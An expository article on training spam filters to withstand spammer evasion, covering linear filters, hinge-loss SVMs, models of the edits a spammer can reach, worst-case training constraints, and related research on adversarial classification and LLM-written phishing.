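# Classifying everything a spammer can reach as spam: worst-case constraints on a filter and when they can be solved

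## How a spam filter decides and what a spammer can change

A spam filter is a program that sorts incoming email into spam and legitimate mail (ham). Most filters learn from examples. Engineers collect messages that users have marked as spam or ham, and a training procedure searches for a formula that separates the two groups. This works as long as new spam resembles old spam, but spammers have a strong incentive to change their messages. They can reword a blocked advertisement for pills until it gets through, while still selling the same product.

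One defence against rewording is for the designer to specify the changes a spammer could make to a known spam message, then train the filter to classify every resulting version as spam. Whether anyone can solve that training problem depends on how the filter classifies messages and which changes the designer specifies.

### The linear filter

A filter first turns each message into a feature vector, a list of numbers. In the simplest scheme, each number is the count of one word from a fixed vocabulary. With a toy vocabulary of "viagra", "free" and "meeting", a message that contains "viagra" once, "free" twice and "meeting" not at all becomes (1, 2, 0). Word order and words outside the vocabulary don't affect the vector. Real vocabularies are much longer. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek used just under 290,000 features, extracted from messages that Hotmail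 users had labelled.

Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) explained that SpamBayes and DSPAM, two filters of the time, counted a word only once per message, however often it occurred. A third filter, POPFile, counted every occurrence, which a spammer could exploit to get messages delivered.

A linear filter gives each word a weight and adds up. Its score is

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

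where x is the feature vector, w is the list of weights, d is the number of features and b is a constant. The filter classifies the message as spam if the score is at least 0. For the toy vocabulary, let w = (2, 1, −1) and b = −2. Each "viagra" adds 2 points, each "free" adds 1 and each "meeting" takes 1 away. The message (1, 2, 0) scores 2·1 + 1·2 − 1·0 − 2 = 2, so it counts as spam.

Many well-known filters have this form. Naive Bayes, long the most popular method, multiplies one ratio per word, the word's probability in spam divided by its probability in ham. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum with one weight per word, as Lowd and Meek set out. SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, also relies on a linear classifier, according to Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. Newer filters are often neural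 networks, whose score is not a weighted sum of the word counts. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) attacked six of these in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*. It still makes sense to start with the linear filter, because one can work out the effect of an added word by hand.

To choose w and b, a training procedure needs a measure of how badly a filter does on each message. The support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for training linear filters, uses the hinge loss

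max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)),

with y = +1 for spam and y = −1 for ham. A spam that scores 2 has a loss of 0. A spam that scores 0.5 has a loss of 0.5 even though the filter gets it right, because the loss only vanishes once the score is at least 1 on the correct side. A spam that scores −1 has a loss of 2. Demontis and colleagues write the SVM training problem as

minimise over w and b: ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

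where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and C > 0 sets how heavily the losses count against the preference for small weights. Every training message adds one term to the sum. The problem is convex (any local minimum is also a global one), and standard software solves it.

A filter makes a false positive when it classifies ham as spam and a false negative when it lets spam through. Suppose a colleague lists three times when she is free for a meeting, and the filter represents her message as (0, 3, 1). Its score is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, so the toy filter blocks it. Changing b from −2 to −3 lowers her message's score to −1, which lets it through, but it also lowers the spam's score from 2 to 1 and leaves the spammer less work. Any threshold involves this trade-off. Lowd and Meek compared their filters at a fixed false positive rate, with each filter blocking 10% of ham, and they attributed part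 of this high rate to users mislabelling messages.

### Evasion becomes a research problem

Well before anyone had a theory of evasion, spammers evaded filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, and they moved on to new tricks when engineers rebuilt the filters by hand. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a two-player game. The spammer earns a fixed gain for each spam that passes and incurs a cost W(x, x′) for changing a message from x to x′. His best move is to send the lowest-cost version that the filter lets through, which the paper calls the minimum cost camouflage, provided that it costs less than the gain.

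Against naive Bayes, each possible change carries a penalty for the spammer and lowers the score by a known amount, so the spammer looks for the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that lowers it far enough. This is a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time. Dalvi and colleagues found that rounding the scores made the problem manageable.

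They tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. They penalised each false positive 10, 100 or 1,000 times as heavily as a missed spam, because they considered false positives far more serious. At the lowest penalty, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spams. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words per message, the same filter missed all 481. A filter that accounted for the spammer's best move missed 93 and had no false positives.

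The recovery is impressive, but it depends on the spammer making his best move. Suppose naive Bayes would block a spam that the spammer could easily have disguised. The formulas of Dalvi and colleagues assign zero probability to his sending it undisguised, so the anticipating filter classifies the original as ham, and a spammer who changed nothing would get through.

The game also gave the spammer perfect knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic and gave him something more modest: he can send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones it blocks. They measured the filter's weakness by its minimal adversarial cost,

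MAC(c, a) = min { a(x) : c(x) = 0 },

the lowest cost a(x) of any message x that the classifier c lets through. Their cost function was

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵃ is the message the spammer would most like to send and aᵢ > 0 is the price of changing feature i by one unit. The product's name would carry a high price, since a sales pitch without it is not worth much.

A linear filter is easy for this attacker to evade if its features can take any real value. With a polynomial number of test messages, he can estimate every weight as closely as he likes. He then needs to change only the feature with the largest ratio of weight to the penalty for changing it, |wᵢ|/aᵢ. Features that record only whether a word is present are harder to exploit, because he can flip each one only once. Lowd and Meek proved that with such features, even determining whether a given feature can ever affect the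 verdict is NP-complete. If every change carries the same penalty, though, he can still find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

In practice the spammer does better than that. In simulated attacks on two linear filters, using a dictionary of 23,000 words, the spammer changed a median of 23 words to get a message past naive Bayes and 10 to get one past a maximum entropy filter. These medians exclude the runs in which the search never got started, 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy. In the companion paper on good words, Lowd and Meek looked at lists of words that work for many messages at once. Adding 30 words got half of the blocked spam past either filter if the spammer could send test messages, and 150 or fewer were enough if he had to guess.

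### The reachable region

All of this work concerns the move that takes the spammer the least effort. A more cautious designer can consider every move the spammer could make instead of predicting which one he will choose. For a spam message with feature vector x, the reachable region R(x) is the set of all feature vectors x′ that the designer assumes a spammer can produce from x. It always contains x itself, because the spammer may send the message unchanged. For ham, R(x) contains only x, because the designer assumes, as Dalvi and colleagues do, that the spammer can't alter other people's legitimate mail.

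The word "assumes" matters here. R(x) is a modelling choice, and researchers have made it in quite different ways.

The region closest to the early papers limits the total cost of the changes: R(x) = {x′ : Σᵢ aᵢ|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ B}, for some budget B. Some version in this region gets past the filter exactly when the minimal adversarial cost is at most B. For the toy spam (1, 2, 0), let aᵢ be 4 for the count of "viagra" and 1 for the other two counts. With a budget of 3, the spammer can't remove "viagra", but he can add three "meeting"s, or remove one "free" and add two "meeting"s. Either way, the score falls from 2 to −1 and the message passes. With a budget of 2, he can only lower the score to 0, which still counts as spam.

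If a unit change to any feature counts as 1 toward the spammer's limit, the region becomes a norm ball, the set of points within some distance r of x: R(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r}. The distance here is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes. The other common choice is ℓ2, the straight-line distance. Demontis and colleagues argue that ℓ1 suits text, where a spammer wants to alter few words, and that ℓ2 suits images, where small changes to many pixels are hard to see.

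An ℓ2 ball fits word counts poorly because it includes vectors that no email can have. The vector (0.18, 1.59, 0.41) is within distance 1 of (1, 2, 0) and passes the filter with a score of about −0.45, but every whole-number vector in the same ball scores at least 0. The ball also contains (1, 2, −1), which has a negative count for "meeting". *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) proposes regions for data whose values are always positive and tests them on wine measurements, but most word counts in any one message are zero.

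Often the spammer leaves his sales text unchanged and pads it with innocent words. The region then allows only additions: R(x) = {x′ : x′ⱼ ≥ xⱼ for every j, and Σⱼ(x′ⱼ − xⱼ) ≤ m}, where m is the number of words he may add. This was the simplest scenario that Dalvi and colleagues tested, with features that recorded only whether each word was present. Demontis and colleagues also allowed only additions when they simulated attacks on a detector of malicious PDF files, because removing a keyword may break the file. They capped each keyword's count at the largest value in the training data.

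In the reverse case, the opponent deletes words. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, considered an opponent who can set up to K features of each message to zero. In symbols, R(x) = {x∘(1 − α) : αⱼ ∈ {0, 1}, Σⱼαⱼ ≤ K}, where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and αⱼ = 1 means that word j is deleted. With K = 1, the toy spam can become (0, 2, 0) or (1, 0, 0), both of which score 0 and barely count as spam. With K = 2, it can become (0, 0, 0), which contains none of the filter's words, scores −2 and passes. Globerson and Roweis point out that K must be limited, because an opponent who can delete everything leaves the filter no features to use.

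A softer version lets the spammer use words more or less often. Teo, Globerson and colleagues, in *Convex Learning with Invariances*, allowed him to multiply up to K of the counts by factors between l and u, with l ≤ 1 ≤ u:

R(x) = {x∘α : α ∈ [l, u]^d, at most K of the αⱼ differ from 1}.

With l = 0.5, u = 1.5 and K = 1, the count of "free" in the toy spam can be anything from 1 to 3. With l = 0 and u = 1, the spammer can delete words, as in the earlier model, or reduce their counts. The model was meant to cover spammers who insert common words as well as those who avoid telltale ones, but multiplying a count of zero still gives zero. So the spammer can repeat a "meeting" that is already there but can't add the first one, which would be his most useful change to the toy spam.

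A spammer can also substitute words, writing "V1agra" for "Viagra" (an example from Teo and colleagues) or "cash" for "money" (from Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*). To model this, the designer lists the acceptable replacements for each word, and R(x) is the set of all messages the spammer can assemble from the lists. In the toy example, "v1agra" is not in the vocabulary, so the swap turns (1, 2, 0) into (0, 2, 0), which has a score of 0. If the spammer also replaces one "free" with "complimentary", the vector becomes (0, 1, 0) and the message passes.

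Li and Vorobeychik object that distance-based costs treat swapping one word for another as a large change, because it alters two counts, even though a human reader hardly notices. They measured a swap by its effect on the content instead, and on email from the Enron corpus the attacker's costs came out much lower. A designer who relies on plain distance will therefore tend to draw the region a spammer can reach too small. The region can also be too large. As Teo and colleagues note, one substitution and one insertion turn "Viagra" into "diagram", a word that a filter should not block.

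At the extreme, *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues) includes a "free-range" model that lets an attacker corrupt the data arbitrarily.

### From feature vectors back to messages

Each of these regions is a set of feature vectors, but a spammer edits text. Sometimes he can easily turn a change in features into a change in text. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes an attack that changes a message's features in many small steps until an SVM misclassifies it. The small steps don't correspond to any actual message, but the attacker uses them to find the features that mattered most, then adds the corresponding "magic words" to the spam.

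Other changes are harder to express as word counts. Hotoğlu and colleagues observe that earlier research on spam had concentrated on added words, and they tested changes to characters, whole sentences and AI-generated paragraphs as well. Nobody has a simple formula for the set of word counts that a rewritten paragraph could have. An experimenter can avoid this difficulty by choosing a short list of edits beforehand. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) applies a few predefined surface changes to a small set of spam text messages and records the filter's spam probability after each one. Such a list is easy to check, but it provides little evidence about how the filter would handle other edits.

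### How many versions there are

A designer who wants to check every point of R(x) needs to know how many there are, which depends on whether counts must be whole numbers.

| Region | Whole-number counts | Real-valued counts |
|---|---|---|
| Delete up to K words | finite | finite, since each word either stays or goes |
| Substitute words from fixed lists | finite | finite, for the same reason |
| Add up to m words | finite | infinite |
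| Scale up to K counts by factors in [l, u] | finite | infinite |
| Norm ball of radius r | finite | infinite |
| Total cost of at most B | finite if every change has a positive price | infinite |

If the designer sets no limit on added words, the region is infinite even with whole numbers.

A finite region can still be too large to search. Globerson and Roweis report that in many of their experiments K had to be around ten. A message with 200 different words has more than 2 × 10¹⁶ versions with ten of them missing. Additions produce far more versions, since there are roughly 7 × 10⁶⁸ ways to choose 20 different words from a 23,000-word dictionary. No computer can go through such a list for one message, let alone for a training set of thousands. A finite region this large therefore needs much the same treatment as an infinite one, which is to find the dangerous points without checking all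 the others.

The toy filter gives the smallest infinite case. Suppose the spammer starts from (1, 2, 0), may add up to three "meeting"s, and changes nothing else. If t is the number he adds, the reachable region is

R(x) = {(1, 2, t) : 0 ≤ t ≤ 3},

and the score is 2 − t. One added "meeting" brings the score down to 1 and two bring it to 0, which still counts as spam. With three the score is −1 and the message passes, at a hinge loss of 2. (Against a filter that ignores repeats, the second and third "meeting" would achieve nothing.)

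Let t be any real number between 0 and 3. This is a simplification, since a spammer can only write "meeting" a whole number of times, which would give the region just four points. The simplification is fairly natural, because many filters divide counts by message length or otherwise reweight them, so their features take fractional values. It also doesn't change the lowest score for this filter, which comes at t = 3, and the spammer can send that message.

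## The rule that everything within the spammer's reach counts as spam

Once a designer has chosen a reachable region for each spam in the training set, she can require the filter to classify all of it as spam. For a linear filter, the requirement is

w·x′ + b ≥ 0 for every x′ in R(xᵢ) and every training spam xᵢ.

The conservative labelling rule counts every version of a spam message within the spammer's reach as spam. Ham still has to score below 0 only as its sender wrote it. If a spam message's region contains a continuous range of versions, it imposes infinitely many constraints, but the lowest score in the region determines whether the message satisfies them all.

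The toy filter from the previous section, with w = (2, 1, −1) and b = −2, breaks the rule because the spammer can change the spam (1, 2, 0) to (1, 2, 3), which scores −1. Suppose the training set also contains two hams, (0, 1, 3) and (2, 0, 3), the second perhaps from a pharmacist arranging meetings about the drug. Changing b alone can't repair the filter, because it has to pass (2, 0, 3) and block (1, 2, 3), and under these weights the two have the same score whatever b is. With w = (1, 2, −1) and b = −1, the filter satisfies the rule and passes both hams, since every version (1, 2, t) of the spam scores 4 − t, which is at least 1 for t between 0 and 3, and both hams score −2.

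Whatever the spammer sends is in R(x), and the filter classifies everything in R(x) as spam, so no move he can make gets the spam through. This holds even if he can read the weights or send as many test messages as he likes. The filter therefore doesn't rely on secrecy, which Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) argue in *Strategic Classification* is not a robust defence, because details of a classifier leak and outsiders can often work them out from its decisions. The guarantee also holds if the spammer doesn't choose his best move. The anticipating filter of Dalvi and colleagues let through a spammer who changed nothing, but this one catches him because R(x) contains x.

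For some training sets, no filter satisfies the rule for every spam. Teo and colleagues therefore turn the worst case into a loss. For a linear filter, each spam's hinge loss in the SVM training problem gives way to its worst-case loss,

max over x′ in R(xᵢ) of max(0, 1 − (w·x′ + b)),

and the training procedure minimises the total as before. A version that passes has a negative score and therefore a loss above 1, so a training spam satisfies the rule exactly when its worst-case loss is at most 1. It follows that the number of training spams a spammer could disguise never exceeds the sum of their worst-case losses. For the spam (1, 2, 0), the worst-case loss is 2 under the old toy filter and 0 under the new one.

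### Known spam and new spam

The guarantee covers altered versions of spam the designer already has. If next week's spam rewords a training message and stays within that message's region, the filter will catch it. A linear filter also catches any average of covered versions, because the score of an average is the average of the scores. But spam for a product nobody has advertised before may lie outside every region, in which case the designer has to hope that the filter generalises from its training examples.

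In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) worked out how many examples this takes. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its filter's error rate is within ε of the best that any filter of the same type could achieve. When a spammer can alter messages, a message counts as an error if the filter mislabels any version in its region.

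The amount of data depends on how flexible the type of filter is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that filters of this type can divide into spam and ham in every possible way. With two features, a straight line can divide three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but it can't divide any four points in all sixteen, so the VC dimension is 3. For linear filters on d features it is d + 1. To bring in the spammer, Cullina and colleagues give each filter a third output, "always wrong", for messages whose region contains both labels. The VC dimension of these altered filters is the adversarial VC dimension D, and the learner needs at most a constant times

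(D log(D/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples. For linear filters and norm balls they prove that D is still d + 1, so by this measure learning against a spammer takes no more data than learning without one. For other types of filter, D can be arbitrarily larger or smaller than the ordinary VC dimension.

This result is less reassuring for spam because its proof gives every message, including ham, a region of the same convex shape, symmetric around the message. A region that allows only additions isn't symmetric, a deletion region depends on which words the message contains, and ham here has no region beyond itself. The formula is also a very loose upper bound. For ε = 0.1 and the 290,000 features that Lowd and Meek used, it gives about 430 million messages before multiplying by the constant.

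PAC learning also assumes that the spammer's starting messages come from the same distribution as the training data. Globerson and Roweis observe that the words in spam change very rapidly. In their example, the word "hurricane" may identify spam in the training set but be missing from later spam.

### Will spammers stay inside the region?

Even for known spam, the guarantee is useful only if four conditions hold. Spammers have to stay inside the region, everything in it has to be spam, the filter has to satisfy the rule without blocking too much ham, and the worst case has to be worth planning for. Researchers have questioned all four.

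A region can be wrong by containing vectors that no real message has, which wastes protection, or by missing messages that spammers do send, which voids the guarantee. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) studied the first error in data on network intrusion and phishing (email or websites that pose as a trusted party to obtain passwords or money). Features in such data depend on one another. For example, a network connection that uses the UDP protocol can't have the flags that belong to TCP, a different protocol.

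They learned these dependencies from the data. Their method starts with every constraint that could link the features and deletes each one that a real example contradicts. If two yes/no features are always both yes or both no in the data, the method keeps the constraint that they are equal. Up to 82% of the examples from standard attack algorithms violated the learned constraints. When the researchers limited the attacks to examples that satisfied these constraints, a model's accuracy rose by up to 34%.

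A designer could use such constraints to remove impossible vectors from R(x), which would spare some ham. This is risky because a combination that no spammer has tried yet looks impossible in past data. Sheatsley and colleagues guard against this by using the least restrictive set of constraints their method can learn. Designers can also remove fewer vectors when the features are plain word counts, since almost any list of non-negative whole numbers corresponds to some message.

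The other error is more serious, and language models have made it more likely. A model can rewrite a whole email, changing dozens of word counts at once and moving the message outside any small ball around the original. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) used commercial models, including OpenAI's and DeepSeek's, to generate phishing emails and compared them with legitimate mail by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The generated emails were closer to legitimate mail than older phishing emails were. This makes evasion more plausible but doesn't show that the emails would get past a filter. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier work in which rephrasing by a language model substantially lowered the detection accuracy of Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin, Proofpoint and SVMs.

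Other results suggest the opposite. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) describes detectors that clean up text more thoroughly before classifying it. They reached 94.26% accuracy in a deployment setting, and the paper reports that they also remained effective against phishing written by ChatGPT and Llama.

The disagreement may come partly from the choice of model and detector. *SoK* (2025), a review of phishing written by language models, kept the prompts and procedure fixed and changed only the model that wrote the emails. Detection rates changed significantly for every detector, and not always in the same direction. Of the emails written by DeepSeek, the detector SecureNet caught 7.4%, while the detector XGBoost caught 87.8%. So a designer who tests a filter against one model's rewrites can't assume that it will withstand another's.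 All of this evidence concerns phishing, and the results may differ for advertising spam.

Without a formula for rewritten text, the designer can't simply widen the region to cover every rewrite. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe a related difficulty with attacks on language models. They count spam misclassified as safe among the field's early, well-defined problems. Researchers could limit attacks on images to a small distance from the original, because a classifier that answers "dog" after a cat is replaced with a dog is correct. No such limit makes sense for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce harmful output, because no prompt should produce that output. Rando and colleagues see little hope for principled defences against unbounded attacks.

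Spam is a more favorable case, because the rewritten message must still sell the pills. But that limits the message's meaning, while the regions in the previous section limit its word counts. One solution is to use features that rewording doesn't change. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a message that spreads malware through a link, which is much less useful to the spammer without the link. If the filter has a feature for such a link and the region holds that feature fixed, rewriting the surrounding text doesn't change it. The spammer can still change where the link points, so the designer has to choose a feature that this doesn't change either.

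### Is everything in the region still spam?

Teo and colleagues justify training on altered messages by assuming that the alterations leave the correct label essentially unchanged, and they stress that this holds only close to the original. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a slight rotation, but it becomes a 9 if turned far enough. Similarly, the edits that turn "Viagra" into "diagram" can change a message's correct label. A designer who worries about missing something will be tempted to make the region large enough to include such edits.

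*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes the resulting fault, in which a classifier's output stays the same when the input changes in a way that should change the label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that training for robustness can cause this excessive invariance. They attacked classifiers of MNIST handwritten digits that had been made robust to any change within a norm ball. For each digit, their attack finds the closest training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and copies over as little of the difference as it can. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but the robust classifiers still classified it as a 3.

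One of the classifiers had a mathematical certificate that, for 87% of test images, its answer was correct and would stay the same as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Tramèr and colleagues then altered images within that limit and asked people what they saw. The classifier's answers matched the human labels for 60% of the images altered automatically. For images altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time, which is no better than chance. The certificate was valid, but some images within the limit showed a different digit, and the classifier had learned to give them the same label as the original.

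A better measure of distance would avoid this only if it placed every rewording of a spam closer to that spam than any ham. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. A designer who had one could label each new message like its nearest known example and never make a mistake. With any other distance, some messages have no right radius, because a ball large enough to include every version that is still spam also includes ham.

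The result applies when the spammer's reach is defined by a distance. A designer can avoid the problem by instead using a short list of substitutions, such as "V1agra" for "Viagra", and checking that none of them turns spam into ham, but the guarantee then covers much less.

I think the MNIST result also overstates the danger for email. The altered digits were artificial, and the classifier's mistakes on them count because an attacker could submit such images. A spammer gains nothing by editing his advertisement into a legitimate message that the filter wrongly blocks. The filter does harm when it blocks honest people who happen to write messages within the spammer's reach. If nobody ever writes a legitimate email with a given vector, classifying that vector as spam does no harm, even if a human reader would call the message ham.

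Teo and colleagues also allow a compromise in which the designer penalizes mistakes on extreme alterations less heavily. Suppose she lets the score needed for zero loss fall steadily from 1 for the original spam to 0 for the version with three added "meeting"s. The old toy filter's worst-case loss then falls from 2 to 1. Any version that scores below 0 still adds to the loss.

### When the rule collides with ham

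How much ham a filter blocks depends on the training set as well as the region. The colleague from the previous section, who listed the times when she was free for a meeting, sent a message with the vector (0, 3, 1). The filter with w = (1, 2, −1) and b = −1 satisfies the rule and lets both training hams through, but it gives her message, which was not in the training set, a score of 4 and blocks it. If the designer adds her message to the training set, a filter with w = (7, 4, −1) and b = −12 satisfies the rule and lets all three hams through. The spam versions then score 3 − t, which is never below 0, while (0, 3, 1) and (2, 0, 3) score −1 and (0, 1, 3) scores −11.

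Now suppose that a training ham has the vector (1, 2, 3). The rule requires the filter to classify this vector as spam, because a spammer can reach it from (1, 2, 0), but the ham's label requires the filter to classify it as ham. No filter on these three features, whether linear or a neural network, can do both, because it receives the same three numbers for the two messages. Training with losses instead of strict constraints would still produce a filter, but some loss would be unavoidable. If the filter gives the vector a score of s, the spam's worst-case loss is at least max(0, 1 − s) and the ham's loss is max(0, 1 + s). These add up to at least 2 for every s.

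A linear filter can fail even when no ham lies in any spam region. Suppose the hams are (0, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 3), and the spammer can reach their average, (1, 2, 3). If a linear filter scores both hams below 0, it also scores the spam below 0 and lets it through. A non-linear filter could succeed here. In general, if the regions are closed and bounded, a linear filter can satisfy the rule and keep all the training ham exactly when no weighted average of points in the spam regions equals a weighted average of hams.

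Enlarging the region can only make these conflicts worse. Cullina and colleagues prove that if one attacker can reach everything that another can, the lowest error rate any filter can achieve against him is at least as high. By the same reasoning, a filter trained against the stronger attacker makes no more errors against the weaker one than against the stronger. Overestimating the spammer's reach is therefore safe for catching spam, but it causes more mail from honest senders to be blocked. If spammers increasingly start from text that resembles legitimate mail, as the similarity scores for generated phishing suggest, even modest regions will contain more legitimate mail.

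When a clash occurs, the designer can try to add a feature that distinguishes the two messages, such as who sent them. She can also shrink the region or leave that spam without a guarantee. Adding a feature is the most attractive option if the spammer can't easily imitate the honest sender's value for it.

### Is the worst spammer worth planning for?

Globerson and Roweis argue for training a filter for the worst case because the designer can't predict what the opponent will do. Training for the worst deletion avoids having to assume, perhaps wrongly, that words disappear at random. They illustrate this with artificial data in which one of 20 features carries much more weight than the others. As they deleted this feature from more test examples, the error rate of an ordinary SVM rose, while that of the filter trained for the worst case stayed roughly constant.

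Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, call it "overly conservative" to assume an adversary who maximises the defender's loss, especially when that loss is the hinge loss. A spammer doesn't care how far below 0 his message scores as long as it passes. Against the old toy filter, which scores a message 2 − t, he can stop as soon as t exceeds 2, where the hinge loss is just over 1. The worst-case loss is calculated at t = 3, where it is 2. Training may then misclassify more ham to reduce a loss that no spammer has any reason to cause. Li and Vorobeychik instead evaluate the filter on the version that a cost-conscious spammer would send. The designer then needs a model of his costs, although they report that their method tolerates some errors in it.

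This objection applies more to the hinge loss than to the rule. If R(x) contains exactly the versions that are worthwhile for a spammer to produce, he evades the filter exactly when it breaks the rule. The worst case is more pessimistic than the realistic one only if the designer includes versions that aren't worthwhile for him, or if she trains with a loss that keeps growing after the message has passed the filter.

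She usually doesn't know what he can afford, and adversarial risk analysis takes this uncertainty as its starting point. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues apply it to classifiers in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*. They object that earlier game models assume common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's gains, costs and beliefs, which is unrealistic in security. Their designer treats the spammer's choice as random. When a message x′ arrives, she considers every message x he might have started from and estimates the probability p(x → x′) that he would turn x into x′. In the case of two possible mistakes, the filter blocks x′ if

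c_miss · p(spam) · Σₓ p(x → x′) p(x | spam) > c_block · p(ham) · p(x′ | ham),

where c_miss is the cost of missing a spam and c_block is the cost of blocking a ham.

To estimate p(x → x′), the designer simulates many spammers. For each one, she draws a gain, a cost of making changes, and a belief about how likely the filter is to block each version, then works out that spammer's best move. Her estimate is the share of simulated spammers who turn x into x′. The spammer's belief about the filter is the hardest part to model, because it may depend on what he thinks the designer expects of him, and so on indefinitely. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the designer has no more information and using a neutral distribution there.

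The clash over (1, 2, 3) shows how this differs from the conservative rule. Suppose that half of all mail is spam, 1% of spam starts as (1, 2, 0), and the designer thinks a spammer with this message has a 20% chance of adding exactly three "meeting"s. Suppose also that one ham in 1,000 has the vector (1, 2, 3), and that no other spam ends up with it. Before weighting the two mistakes by how bad they are, the spam side of the inequality is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.001 and the ham side is 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005. If both mistakes are equally bad, the filter blocks the message. If blocking a ham is ten times as bad as letting a spam through, the ham side rises to 0.005 and the filter lets the message through. The conservative rule would require blocking it in either case.

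That seems a sensible way to settle a conflict that the rule can't settle, but the designer gives up the guarantee. If she considers a move unlikely and lets the resulting message pass, a spammer who discovers this can use it every time, and her estimate of 20% becomes badly wrong. She also still has to list the attacks spammers could make, which is difficult. I'd trust the probabilities where spammers react slowly and the designer has good records of their past behaviour, and prefer the rule where they can probe the filter and adapt within hours.

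### When honest senders adapt too

So far only the spammer has reacted to the filter, but a shop whose newsletters keep getting marked as spam may also react, by no longer writing "free". Hardt and colleagues model a setting in which everyone can react. A player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant, who has an input x, may change it to y at a cost of c(x, y). In their motivating example, university admissions officers favour applicants from homes with many books, so parents can buy books that nobody reads.

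Moving from "rejected" to "accepted" is worth 2 to Contestant, so he changes his input only if he can reach an accepted one for less than 2. He therefore succeeds exactly when at least one affordable input is accepted. Jury wants the outcome to match the true label of the input he started with. For email, if R(x) contains what the sender of x can afford, the requirements are:

- for spam, w·x′ + b ≥ 0 for every x′ in R(x)
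- for ham, w·x′ + b < 0 for at least one x′ in R(x).

The requirement for spam is the conservative labelling rule. The requirement for ham is weaker than before, because an honest sender needs only one version within reach that passes, and this can resolve a clash. The filter with w = (1, 2, −1) and b = −1 blocks the ham (1, 2, 3), but if its sender replaces one "free" with "available", the vector becomes (1, 1, 3), which scores −1 and passes. The spammer who can only add "meeting"s can't reach that vector. If he could also remove a "free", he could reach it, and the clash would return.

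The designer should be careful about relying on honest senders to rewrite blocked messages. A sender first has to find out that a filter blocked the message and guess why, and many never learn that it was blocked. The conservative rule assumes that ham stays as it is, so it doesn't depend on senders rewriting anything.

The difficulty of Jury's task depends on the cost function. Hardt and colleagues pay special attention to separable costs, which have the form

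c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)},

where c₂ gives a value to the new input and c₁ to the old one. In their spam example, each message has a certain usefulness to the spammer, and a change costs him whatever usefulness it destroys. With such costs, Contestant gets from x to an accepted input y exactly when c₂(y) < c₁(x) + 2. All that matters about the classifier is therefore the lowest value of c₂ among the inputs it accepts, and Jury only has to choose this one number well. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for doing so from labelled examples, while for general costs they show that even coming close to the best classifier is NP-hard. The per-word prices that Lowd and Meek used are not separable, since adding a word and taking it out again both cost something.

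## Why one spam message produces infinitely many constraints

The conservative labelling rule requires a score of at least 0 for every version of a spam that the spammer can reach. For training, it is more convenient to require a score of at least 1, because that is where the hinge loss reaches 0. If z stands for a reachable version of the spam x, the requirement is

w·z + b ≥ 1 for every z in R(x),

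and every ham has to score at most −1. This is no harder to satisfy than the original rule. Suppose a filter obeys the original rule and its highest-scoring training ham scores −δ. Adding δ/2 to b puts every spam version at δ/2 or above and every ham at −δ/2 or below. Multiplying w and b by 2/δ then turns these limits into 1 and −1. For example, the filter with w = (7, 4, −1) and b = −12 gave the versions (1, 2, t) scores of 3 − t and its highest-scoring hams −1. It becomes w = (14, 8, −2) and b = −23, and the versions now score 7 − 2t, which is at least 1 for every t up to 3.

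### Four unknowns and a continuum of constraints

When a filter is running, w and b are fixed and the messages vary. During training it is the other way round: the messages are known numbers, and w and b are the unknowns. The toy filter has four unknowns, w₁, w₂, w₃ and b. The original spam (1, 2, 0) contributes the inequality w₁ + 2w₂ + b ≥ 1. The version (1, 2, 1.5) contributes w₁ + 2w₂ + 1.5w₃ + b ≥ 1, and every other t between 0 and 3 contributes one more. In its strict form, the training problem is

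minimise over w and b: ½‖w‖²
subject to w·z + b ≥ 1 for every z in R(xᵢ) and every spam xᵢ,
and w·xⱼ + b ≤ −1 for every ham xⱼ.

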